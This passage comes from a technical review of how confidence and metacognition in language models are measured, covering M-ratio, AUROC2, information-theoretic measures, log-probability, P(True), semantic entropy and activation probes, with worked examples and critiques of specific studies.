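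A stricter limit is that the fit works only for tasks with exactly two categories and two answers. For tasks with more options, Fleming suggests using AUROC2, but it depends on accuracy, which the M-ratio was meant to correct for.

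## Applying the measures to language models: two-choice tasks and open questions

Servajean and Servajean designed their experiments around this limit. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to judge whether a sentence's tone was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". For the third task, the researchers took sentences containing "the" and deleted one "the" from about half of them. They put each sentence in a new conversation and used a single prompt to ask for both the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

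The second and third tasks used 10,000 sentences per model, far more than the 400 trials that Guggenmos recommends for people. The sentiment task used 20,000 because the models made so few errors on it. With a d′ of 3.24, an unbiased model gets about 5% of answers wrong, which leaves roughly 1,000 errors to fit.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
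| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, so by this measure the stated confidence always left out some of the evidence behind the answers, between 10% and 35% of it. Being better at the task did not guarantee a smaller loss. DeepSeek was the best of the three at telling speech from writing, but its confidence ratings on that task were the least informative, both in absolute terms and relative to its d′.

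The M-ratio helps separate a model's ability to judge its own answers from the difficulty of the task. GPT-5's M-ratio was almost the same on sentiment (0.86) and on speech or writing (0.87), even though its AUROC2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The second task was harder, so GPT-5 had less evidence to base its ratings on, but it used about the same share of that evidence. DeepSeek's M-ratio was also stable across the three tasks, while its AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to 0.57. However, Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.69 on the missing word, so we can't assume that a value measured on one task holds for another.

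In one comparison, the two measures give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to make a point about method. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC2 and the M-ratio mostly agreed. So the case against AUROC2 is strongest for comparisons between tasks, or between models of very different ability.

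Across the nine rows of the table, the M-ratio also correlates with d′, but less strongly than AUROC2 does (rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.9). With only nine values, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance.

### Why a fair M-ratio can go with nearly useless ratings

On the missing word, Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 suggests that its ratings kept most of the evidence, but its AUROC2 of 0.55 is barely above chance. Low d′ explains only part of this low AUROC2. On a continuous confidence scale, an ideal observer with Mistral's d′ of 1.24 would reach an AUROC2 of about 0.70, and one with its meta-d′ of 0.86 would reach about 0.64.

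Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the models used the scale. They used all five levels only on the sentiment task, and Mistral at one point used essentially two. If nearly all answers get the same rating, most pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties, which keep the area close to 0.5 even if the few unusual ratings are informative. Meta-d′ is less affected because the fit estimates the cutoffs separately. But the area of 0.55 is the relevant measure for someone who has to pick out Mistral's errors from its ratings, even though an ideal observer would also have struggled.

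On the sentiment task, when Mistral and DeepSeek rated their confidence at 1, the lowest rating, they were wrong more often than right. An ideal unbiased observer would never do this, since it would switch to the other answer. Servajean and Servajean explain the result by the position of the criterion and the confidence cutoffs. In a separate run of the same task, Mistral's criterion was 0.39, so it gave the less likely answer when the evidence was between 0 and 0.39. A low rating on such an answer is accurate and gives the user information that the answer does not. But these cases were rare, at 1.9% of Mistral's trials and 0.8% of DeepSeek's.

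### Uncertainty that shows in the choice of answer

Uncertainty can affect a model's answers as well as its stated confidence. In a second series of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, instead of asking for confidence ratings. A model that takes its uncertainty into account should then give the risky answer only when the evidence for it is strong, which moves the criterion c.

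GPT-5 shifted its criterion in the right direction on every task. On the speech-or-writing task, its criterion was −0.13 without any mention of risk, and it moved to −1.21 or 1.00 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria generally moved in the right direction too, but by less, and sometimes not detectably. Mistral's criterion on the same task was 0.17 without a warning and 0.15 with a warning that should have raised it.

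A shift in the criterion doesn't show that the model distinguishes weak evidence from strong, since it could be switching away from the risky answer at random. But random switching would lower d′, because it would replace well-supported answers as often as doubtful ones. In 19 of the 27 comparisons between risk settings, d′ did not change significantly. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-5, whose d′ on the missing word differed by up to 41% between settings. In most cases, then, the models seem to have switched the answers that had the least evidence.

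GPT-5 ran with its default medium reasoning, while DeepSeek ran without extended reasoning, so the difference between them may be due to the settings. The missing-word task resembles detection, where the assumption of equally wide bell curves is doubtful. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers consider the assumption safer when the subject sees two stimuli side by side and picks one. Newer models have also appeared since, and the table does not include them.

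### Open questions have no two-choice decision

People rarely ask a language model to choose between two labels. They ask open questions, such as when a union ended or who wrote a novel, and the model can reply with any string of words. An answer like "1905" can be marked right or wrong, but it can't be used to calculate d′, which compares how often the model correctly says "yes" to one kind of question with how often it wrongly says "yes" to another.

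Researchers can still force the data into the required form. Servajean and Servajean describe relabeling the two answer categories as "correct" and "incorrect" instead of, say, "positive" and "negative", but they warn that this may make some of the method's assumptions untenable.

Suppose a model's confidence follows one bell curve for its correct answers and another for its wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher divides the confidence scale into four levels, with cutoffs at −1, 0 and 1. The two upper levels count as the response "correct" and the two lower levels as "incorrect". The highest and lowest levels count as high-confidence responses. The table applies this scale to a model whose curves are 2 standard deviations apart and to one whose curves are 0.5 apart.

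| | Curves 2 apart | Curves 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the upper two levels | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| Wrong answers in the upper two levels | 15.9% | 40.1% |
| "d′" from these two rates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Of those correct answers, share in the top level | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Of those wrong answers, share in the top level | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| "Meta-d′" from these two shares | 2 | 0.5 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |

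The first model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers very well, with an AUROC2 of 0.92, and the second model's does so poorly, at 0.64, yet both have a perfect M-ratio. In a real two-choice task, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the ratings, but here both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio therefore compares the middle of the confidence scale with its ends, and if the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, d′ and meta-d′ must be equal.

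With real data the relabeled ratio won't be exactly 1, because the curves are not ideal and the samples are finite. These deviations reflect the shape of the confidence distribution, or noise, but are easy to mistake for a finding about metacognition.

A study of quantization, which means storing a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, may be a case of this. The researchers put the same 3,000 questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits per weight and in a compressed format. The M-ratio for arts and literature questions was the lowest of four domains in the compressed model (0.61) and the highest in the 16-bit model (1.54). For geography, it was 1.21 in the compressed model and 0.80 in the 16-bit model. But the order of the domains by AUROC2 was the same in both formats. The researchers describe compression as restructuring the model's metacognitive efficiency, although they also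 trace the change to the M-ratio's normalization. If the answers were free-form, the simpler explanation is that the M-ratio had no sound baseline in either format.

Other ratios have the same problem. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a measure called DMC that divides one sensitivity by another, much like the M-ratio, and also needs an estimate of type-1 sensitivity. Rahnev tested the ratio of the observed AUROC2 to the AUROC2 expected of an ideal observer. Computing the expected value requires d′, and even on two-choice tasks the ratio depended strongly on how well people did the task.

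One could also turn each open question into a two-choice one, for example by asking whether a proposed answer is true. This gives a valid d′, but for a different task. Recognizing that 1905 is the right answer can be much easier than producing it.

### Measuring confidence in bits

An alternative comes from information theory and doesn't need a model of the type-1 task at all. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much a confidence rating reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The unit of uncertainty is the bit. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, the uncertainty (or entropy) is 1 bit, and if it is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, the entropy is 0. For an answer that is correct with probability p:

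h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Write r for whether an answer is correct and c for its confidence rating. H(r) is the entropy calculated from the overall accuracy. H(r | c) is the entropy that remains once the rating is known, averaged over the ratings and weighted by how often each occurs. Their difference is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which Dayan calls meta-I:

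meta-I = H(r) − H(r | c)

Dividing metacognitive information by H(r) gives normalized metacognitive information, the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the ratings remove. It is 0 if the ratings are useless and 1 if they identify every error.

We can calculate meta-I for the 200 answers used earlier to draw the type-2 ROC curve. The model got 70% of them right, so H(r) is 0.881 bits. It got 87.5% of the 96 high-confidence answers right (an entropy of 0.544 bits), 63.6% of the 66 medium-confidence answers (0.946 bits), and 36.8% of the 38 low-confidence answers (0.949 bits). The weighted average of these entropies is 0.753 bits. Meta-I is therefore 0.881 − 0.753 = 0.128 bits, and the normalized value is 0.145. The ratings remove only about a seventh of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, even though their AUROC2 of 0.74 seems respectable.

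The raw estimate is slightly too high, because some of the difference in accuracy between confidence levels is due to chance. With 200 answers and three levels, random ratings would appear to carry about 0.007 bits of information on average. With ten levels, they would appear to carry about 0.03 bits, which is no longer negligible next to 0.128. Dayan corrects for this with permutations, in which the researcher shuffles the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the answers, recalculates the information, and repeats this many times. Shuffling destroys any real connection with confidence, so the average result estimates the part due to chance, which the researcher then subtracts from the raw estimate. In the example, this would lower the normalized value from 0.145 to about 0.137.

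Unlike AUROC2 and the M-ratio, the measure doesn't depend on the names of the confidence levels or their order. If a model wrote "low" for its most reliable answers and "high" for its least reliable ones, the ratings would carry the same information as if the labels were the right way round, but AUROC2 would be below 0.5 and a user who trusted the words would be badly misled. The measure is therefore useful for testing whether the information is present in the ratings, but it is a poor guide to whether people can use the ratings as they stand.

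Finer ratings can also carry more information. Dayan reanalyzed data from 20 people who judged which way a faint pattern tilted and rated their confidence on a nearly continuous scale. Dividing the scale into more levels increased the measured information, up to about ten levels. This is reasonable, since someone who can distinguish 80% from 90% knows more than someone who can't. But it means values from studies with different scales or bins are not directly comparable.

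Dayan developed the measure for two-choice tasks, and there is some dispute about whether it suits tasks with more possible answers. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, holds that it does not apply to them and proposes a more general form. Fitousi also tested several information-theoretic measures on 140 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. The measures correlated with the M-ratio and with each other at 0.53 or higher.

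The objection seems too strong for the purpose here. Once an answer key has reduced every answer to right or wrong, the formula works for any number of possible answers, though it ignores which wrong answer the model gave. Fitousi's general form has a different problem. It measures the information that the response shares with the stimulus and the confidence rating taken together, so it includes how well the response matches the stimulus. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time on a balanced two-choice task and always gives the same confidence. Its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so Dayan's measure gives it zero, but Fitousi's general form gives it about 0.37 bits.

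### Four models and a faulty scorer

The largest application to open questions so far is a study of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma-2 and two versions of Llama-3, one trained to follow instructions and one not. The models produced 224,000 answers to factual questions from the public collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. It therefore compared an internal signal with the truth, whereas Servajean and Servajean compared what the models reported with the truth.

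The study has gone through three versions. The first used the M-ratio. The second replaced it with normalized metacognitive information, because the M-ratio is not well defined for open questions. It also reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 43% for Mistral to 60% for Gemma-2, while normalized information fell from about 0.33 to 0.14. The Llama models were in between on both measures, and the ranking by information was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

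The third version, from July 2026, withdrew that finding because the program that marked answers as right or wrong had penalized long ones, which put models that write longer answers at a disadvantage. The study corrected the scorer and checked it against 1,830 human judgments. The normalized information now ranges from 0.151 to 0.300. Its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions.

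A correlation of −0.80 across only four models is not strong support for the original pattern. Two random orderings of four items have a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher, or −0.8 or lower, a third of the time.

It may seem strange that a biased scorer could produce an apparent law about metacognition. The 200 answers show how. Suppose a scorer marks 20 of the 140 correct answers as wrong. The result depends on which ones:

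| Scoring of the same 200 answers | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers marked correctly | 70% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 20 correct answers marked wrong, in proportion at every confidence level | 60% | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 20 correct answers marked wrong, 10 at medium and 10 at low confidence | 60% | 0.82 | 0.30 |

Scoring errors unrelated to confidence weaken the measured link between confidence and correctness, so the model looks worse both at answering and at judging its answers. If the errors fall on low-confidence answers, measured accuracy also drops, but the model's confidence seems much more informative, and the normalized information doubles even though the model hasn't changed. This happens because confidence now predicts the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's own.

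Answer length could easily create the second kind of error. When confidence is averaged over tokens, long answers may get systematically different values from short ones, and a scorer that marks long answers wrong would then make those values look predictive. If some models write longer answers than others, accuracy and information will be inversely related. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened with the four models, but the direction of the relationship is consistent with this explanation.

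The same danger exists whenever a program grades free text, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it because the errors are systematic. In two-choice tasks like those of Servajean and Servajean, the scorer only compares one label with another, so an answer can't lose marks for being wordy. The labels can still be wrong, because people assigned them by judging the tone of the sentences.

### What survived the correction

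The differences between subjects remained after the correction. Confidence was least informative for science and technology in all four models. Before the correction, geography had been the weakest subject for Gemma-2, so the better scorer made the pattern more consistent across models. A single score for a model would hide the differences between subjects, and a user who learned to trust the model's confidence on literature might trust it too much on physics.

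The result on temperature also held. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. As it rose, the models gave fewer correct answers, but the normalized information stayed nearly flat for three of the four. In the second version of the study, it changed by at most 0.025 for those three between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, and by 0.101 for the Llama model without instruction training. For the other three, the extra randomness apparently caused additional errors that could be detected from the token probabilities about as well as the old ones.

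Finally, the models with more informative confidence gained more from abstaining. Before the correction, answering only the half of the questions on which a model was most confident raised accuracy from 43% to 71% for Mistral and from 60% to 77% for Gemma-2. In the corrected data, the four models rank in the same order by this gain as by normalized information. Abstaining this way is useful in practice, but the matching order is weak as independent confirmation. Both quantities come from the same confidence values and the same marks, and any signal that separates right answers from wrong ones will improve accuracy when used to choose which questions to answer. With four models, the orders would also match by chance one time in 24.

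### Dividing by the entropy is not comparing with an ideal observer

The study presents normalized information as a measure of metacognitive efficiency to replace the M-ratio. In practice, it added little to what AUROC2 could already do. In the second version, the two measures ranked the four models identically. The models' accuracies on TriviaQA were all between 43% and 60%, where the entropy of correctness is close to its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy varied only from 0.971 to 0.995, so dividing by it had almost no effect.

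Even with a wider range of accuracies, the division would not do what the M-ratio does on two-choice tasks. Entropy measures all the uncertainty there is to remove, including uncertainty that the evidence behind the answers could not remove. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 at any level of difficulty, but its normalized information is about 0.06 when d′ is 1 and about 0.19 when d′ is 2. Two observers who both make perfect use of their evidence would therefore get scores that differ by a factor of about three.

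Dayan also proposed normalizing meta-I by dividing it by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. In data from people, this measure tracks the M-ratio closely. To show how much the two normalized measures can differ, Dayan simulates someone with a d′ of 1 whose confidence draws on a noisy copy of the original evidence and on a weak additional source. The ratings carry 0.1 bits of information about whether the answers are correct. An ideal observer who had only the evidence behind the answers would provide 0.052 bits, so the simulated person does about twice as well as the ideal by this measure. Dividing by the entropy of correctness, which is 0.89 bits, gives only 0.12.

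When Dayan made the additional source much stronger, the ratings carried 0.62 bits. The ratio to the ideal observer rose to 12, and the normalized information rose to 0.7. Dayan considers the normalized information more useful here, because the person's performance on the original task is no longer a sensible standard for their confidence. This is an argument for using the entropy version with language models, which might judge an answer using knowledge that played no part in producing it. Only the entropy version works on open questions, because the ideal-observer version requires a d′.

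The mixture of questions matters at least as much as their average difficulty. Dayan considers an observer who either knows the answer for certain or guesses between two options, and always knows which it is doing. If this observer is right 69% of the time, its normalized information is 0.31. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is also right 69% of the time and also makes perfect use of its evidence, but scores 0.06. The first observer scores higher because all its errors come from questions on which it had no evidence.

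Trivia questions are probably closer to the first case, since a model often either has a fact or lacks it. The spread from 0.151 to 0.300 among the four models could then partly reflect what kinds of errors they make. The study raised this possibility. A weaker model makes more blatant errors, which are easy to flag, while a stronger model's remaining errors are near misses, where high confidence is understandable. Correcting the scorer removed the inverse link with accuracy that this argument was meant to explain, but the argument still applies to any comparison between models. The differences show which model's confidence is more useful on these questions, but not which model makes better use of its evidence.

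## Reading the internal signal: token probabilities, repeated sampling and probes

The trivia study of four open models measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Three other commonly used internal signals require different kinds of access to the model: the probability it gives to "True" when shown its own answer, the variety among its repeated answers, and the score of a probe.

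| Signal | What the researcher needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more pass through the model |
| Semantic entropy | Text alone, or text and token probabilities | About ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Probe | Activations, and labeled examples for training | One short calculation |

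Only probes require the model's weights or a host that releases activations. Token probabilities are easier to get, but most commercial services still withhold them, as Xia, Zhang and colleagues note in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026).

### Log-probability and the influence of wording

For an answer made up of L tokens, t₁ to t_L, the average log-probability is:

(1/L) × Σ over i of log p(tᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

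The exponential of this number is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below 1, so without the division by L, long answers would score low even if their content was never in doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remark that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

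The signal carries information about correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reports an AUROC2 between 0.76 and 0.85 for the four models on TriviaQA. But Cacioli also calls the signal a measure of fluency, because a token's probability depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how well supported the content is.

Suppose a model answers the question about Norway's union with "It ended in 1905", and the four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Only the year matters, and its probability is 0.95, but the answer gets a geometric mean of 0.64 because the sentence could have opened in many other ways. Another model's answer, "1814", has a probability of 0.7, so it scores higher even though it is wrong and less certain. If that model adds three predictable words with probabilities of 0.99 each, its score rises to 0.91.

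Both distortions occur in practice. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that a single unusual word can pull down the score of a whole answer. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) plotted several measures against output length for Llama 3.1 8B. The raw probability of the sequence made long outputs look uncertain, as expected, while two measures that average over tokens made them look more certain. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so on that task neither trend can reflect real differences in reliability. They correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtracting that prediction from the score.

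Harder math problems tend to need longer solutions, so dividing a solution's log-probability by its length can discard useful information. *TokUR* (2025) found that doing this made log-probability worse at detecting wrong solutions on three sets of math problems, and that length alone was a competitive predictor. A log-probability score that does well on math may therefore do so largely because it reflects the number of tokens.

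Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter. But Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often give the chosen letter a probability close to 1, which leaves little variation to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### P(True)

Another way to avoid the effect of wording is to ask the model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer a question, then showed them the question again with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model's next token selects option A. It can be read without having the model write anything. A written answer would be a report, and a coarse one, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 would usually both produce "True".

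Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding examples improved the calibration much more than the AUROC, so they mostly corrected the scale of the probabilities and added little information about which answers were wrong. Including five sampled answers to the same question in the prompt also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

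P(True) is most likely to fail when whatever caused a wrong answer also affects the model's judgment of it. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects. They also point out that a language model usually can't distinguish text it wrote from text someone else put in the prompt. P(True) is therefore a judgment about the text, and needn't draw on anything that happened while the model was answering.

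### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, compares many answers to the same question and ignores differences in phrasing. In the version by Farquhar and colleagues, the model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. Another language model then judges, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the two answers go into the same cluster. The probability P(C) of a cluster is the sum of its members' probabilities, rescaled so that all the clusters add up to 1. The semantic entropy of the question is:

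SE = −Σ over clusters C of P(C) × log₂ P(C)

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each cluster can replace P(C). Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well.

Suppose six of ten answers give 1905 as the year, three give 1814 and one gives 1907. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten give 1905 in ten different phrasings, the semantic entropy is zero. Entropy calculated from the exact strings would then be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, even though all ten agree on the year. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as confusing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

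Farquhar and colleagues compared methods for predicting errors on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without clustering, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the final activations. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and it has done better on some newer models. Xia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True) and 0.73 to 0.81 for entropy over twenty sampled answers. Their task was different, so model size may not fully explain the higher P(True) scores.

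Clustering errors can make a correct answer look uncertain. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year, and the algorithm put these in separate clusters. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the judgments of implication with distances between numerical representations of the answers, but this method also needs a threshold for how close two answers must be to count as the same. Entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, for which ten samples could give ten different correct answers.

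### Why sampling measures behavior

The count-based version of semantic entropy uses only text, so two networks that give the same answers equally often will get the same score even if their internal computations are entirely different. Answers can also vary without any part of the network representing the uncertainty, just as tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of one bit although the coin contains no estimate of anything. Farquhar and colleagues, however, take the success of their method as a sign that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested.

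The opposite case is a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. The entropy is then zero, which normally indicates confidence, and taking more samples is unlikely to help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to detect such errors.

A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer may still produce the right one when tested differently. Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and asked for the word. For a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked "unilateralism" out of four options every time, and produced it in all 20 samples when told that the word begins with "u". This example is unusually clear, but the pattern is common. Across six models, English words that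 a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts came up within 20 more samples 61.6% of the time when the prompt included the correct first letter, compared with 11.2% for a plain retry and 4.8% with a wrong letter. In Chinese, including the first character raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%.

The letter also gives the model new information, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be searching for words that fit both the letter and the definition rather than retrieving one it had already chosen. In either case, the model can connect the definition to the right word, and 21 samples did not reveal this ability.

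### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher has to choose a token position, a layer, a label and a type of regression. The token position determines what the probe can assess. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) record activations after the model has processed the question but before it starts answering. Their probes, trained on trivia questions, also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated predictions. A probe at this position can estimate whether the model is likely to succeed, but evaluating a particular answer requires activations from that answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found a strong signal just after the question, a decline as the model wrote, and a peak at the tokens that contain the answer. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the answer token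 for a question about the capital of South Carolina is "Columbia".

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. If they choose the layer using the same data on which they report the result, the reported score will be too high, because the best of thirty noisy scores is partly luck. Xia and colleagues measured this effect with probes trained to predict whether a model would recognize a word it had failed to produce. When they chose the layer using the test data, the areas under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. When they used only the training data to choose it, seven of the eight results were no longer distinguishable from chance.

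The label is whatever the researcher wants to predict, such as whether the answer is correct. The probe also learns any systematic errors in the labels. For example, a probe trained on the marks from Cacioli's original scorer, which penalized long answers, would have partly learned to predict answer length.

The regression is usually logistic. Write x for the list of activations, with each one rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. The probe's score is:

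score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training sets the weights w, one per activation, and the constant b. A layer often has 2,000 to 4,000 activations, so with a few hundred examples the regression can fit even random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and report results only on questions held out of training.

Researchers mostly prefer a linear probe to a small neural network because a more powerful classifier might compute the label itself from other information in the activations. But a linear probe can miss information, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether the majority of five answers by GPT-OSS-20B would be right. With the model set to reason at length, a linear probe reached an area under the curve of 0.64 and a small network reached 0.76.

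Probes also tend to do worse on new kinds of questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, though they adjusted all of its weights, so this was not strictly a probe. After training on trivia alone, the model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on completing passages of text. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC for completing passages to 0.853.

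### What the controls rule out

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, ran several controls on a probe with nearly perfect scores. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each, from which the researchers made 1,400 worked solutions, 500 correct and 900 with an error planted in one step. The result might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, or it might come from the wrong operation or percentage. The program recalculated any later steps from the wrong value.

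The researchers gave these partial solutions to five small model variants: Qwen2.5-3B, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. They trained linear probes to distinguish contexts with a planted error from clean ones. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.98 for every variant, and 0.997 for the larger Llama. Six measures based on the models' token probabilities did far worse, and the best of them reached only 0.694.

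A probe might succeed because its training data contained near-copies of the test problems. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis with all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split, and the areas changed by at most 0.003. The probe might also have learned a separate surface feature for each type of error. To test this, they trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth, and no result fell below 0.916. Off-by-one errors, which are the hardest to notice in the text, were among the hardest for the probe to detect.

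A probe on the embedding layer tests whether the signal depends on the network's computation. This layer converts each token into a list of numbers before the network combines information across tokens. At the last token of the prompt, the embedding-layer probe had an area of exactly 0.500, and Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal arises from computation. But this control is weak, because if every prompt ends with the same token, the embedding at that position is identical for clean and corrupted problems, and no probe could tell them apart.

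When Goel and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the prompt instead, the embedding-layer probe reached about 0.91 on Qwen2.5-3B. No processing has happened at that layer, although they attribute the result to processing somewhere in the network. The average reflects little more than which tokens the prompt contains. So a list of tokens seems to provide most of the separation between clean and corrupted contexts, perhaps because planted errors introduce unusual numbers and units. The researchers acknowledge that such cues correlate with the label.

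This may also explain why the area at the last token jumps by about 0.4 between the embedding layer and the next one, which they leave as an open question, since one layer is enough for the last position to collect information from earlier tokens. The best layer reached 0.99, so the network's computation still appears to add something, but much less than the comparison with 0.500 suggests.

For probes that predict correctness, a similar control is a classifier given only simple features of the question. Xia and colleagues used the target word's frequency, its length, its number of tokens and the pool of words it came from. The classifier predicted failures to name a word with an area under the curve of 0.60 to 0.61 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese. The probes on activations reached 0.65 to 0.67 in Chinese, so they predicted failures in that language less well than the four simple features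 did.

Shuffling the labels tests the procedure. If the researcher assigns labels at random, the probe has nothing to learn, so a score well above 0.5 must come from a mistake, such as using the test data to choose the layer. Xia and colleagues got about 0.51 with shuffled labels. Passing this test shows that the probe found a real pattern, but the pattern could still be word frequency.

### A probe that detects errors and does not predict failure

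Goel and colleagues also tested whether the same probes could predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. At the layers where the probes detected errors almost perfectly, they predicted failure no better than guessing, with areas under the curve between 0.47 and 0.53.

The models' text gave no warning of errors either. None of the four variants without extended reasoning hedged in any of its 258 answers. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the scores fell at two extreme values, with about the same error rate at each. Turning on extended reasoning in Qwen3-4B barely changed error detection, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 1.2% on problems with a planted error and from 29.1% to 12.8% on clean problems. The reasoning variant wrote only about 90 tokens per answer, which is very short for such a model, so a length limit may have cut off its solutions.

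Goel and colleagues tried using the probes to correct errors as they happened. One method regenerated the previous step whenever the probe flagged an error. The share of corrupted problems flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but the method corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong. Another method sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On the larger Llama, it corrected four answers and made none wrong. Before running the study, the researchers had also predicted that a signal lasting several steps would indicate failure better than a brief peak, but neither indicated failure.

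The activations may still contain information about whether the model will fail. The experiment can't rule this out, because the probes learned to distinguish corrupted contexts from clean ones. They should give every corrupted problem a high score, and nothing in their training links the remaining differences between those problems to the final answer. Similarly, a test that reliably detects an infection may not predict which infected patients will recover. Testing whether the activations contain information about failure would require training a probe to predict failure.

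The failure label is also awkward. Under the study's formula, a problem counts as a failure only if the model gets it wrong with the planted error and right without it. Taken literally, the formula treats problems the model gets wrong both times as non-failures, and these would be the majority, since accuracy on clean problems was never above 31%. Few problems can have counted as failures, which makes the areas under the curve imprecise. The detection result holds for the label "this context contains a planted error" but can't be carried over to "this answer will be wrong".

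### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

A probe trained to predict whether the model's own answers are correct avoids this mismatch, but it may succeed only because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Using the first model's success to predict the second's then gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, without any access to the second model.

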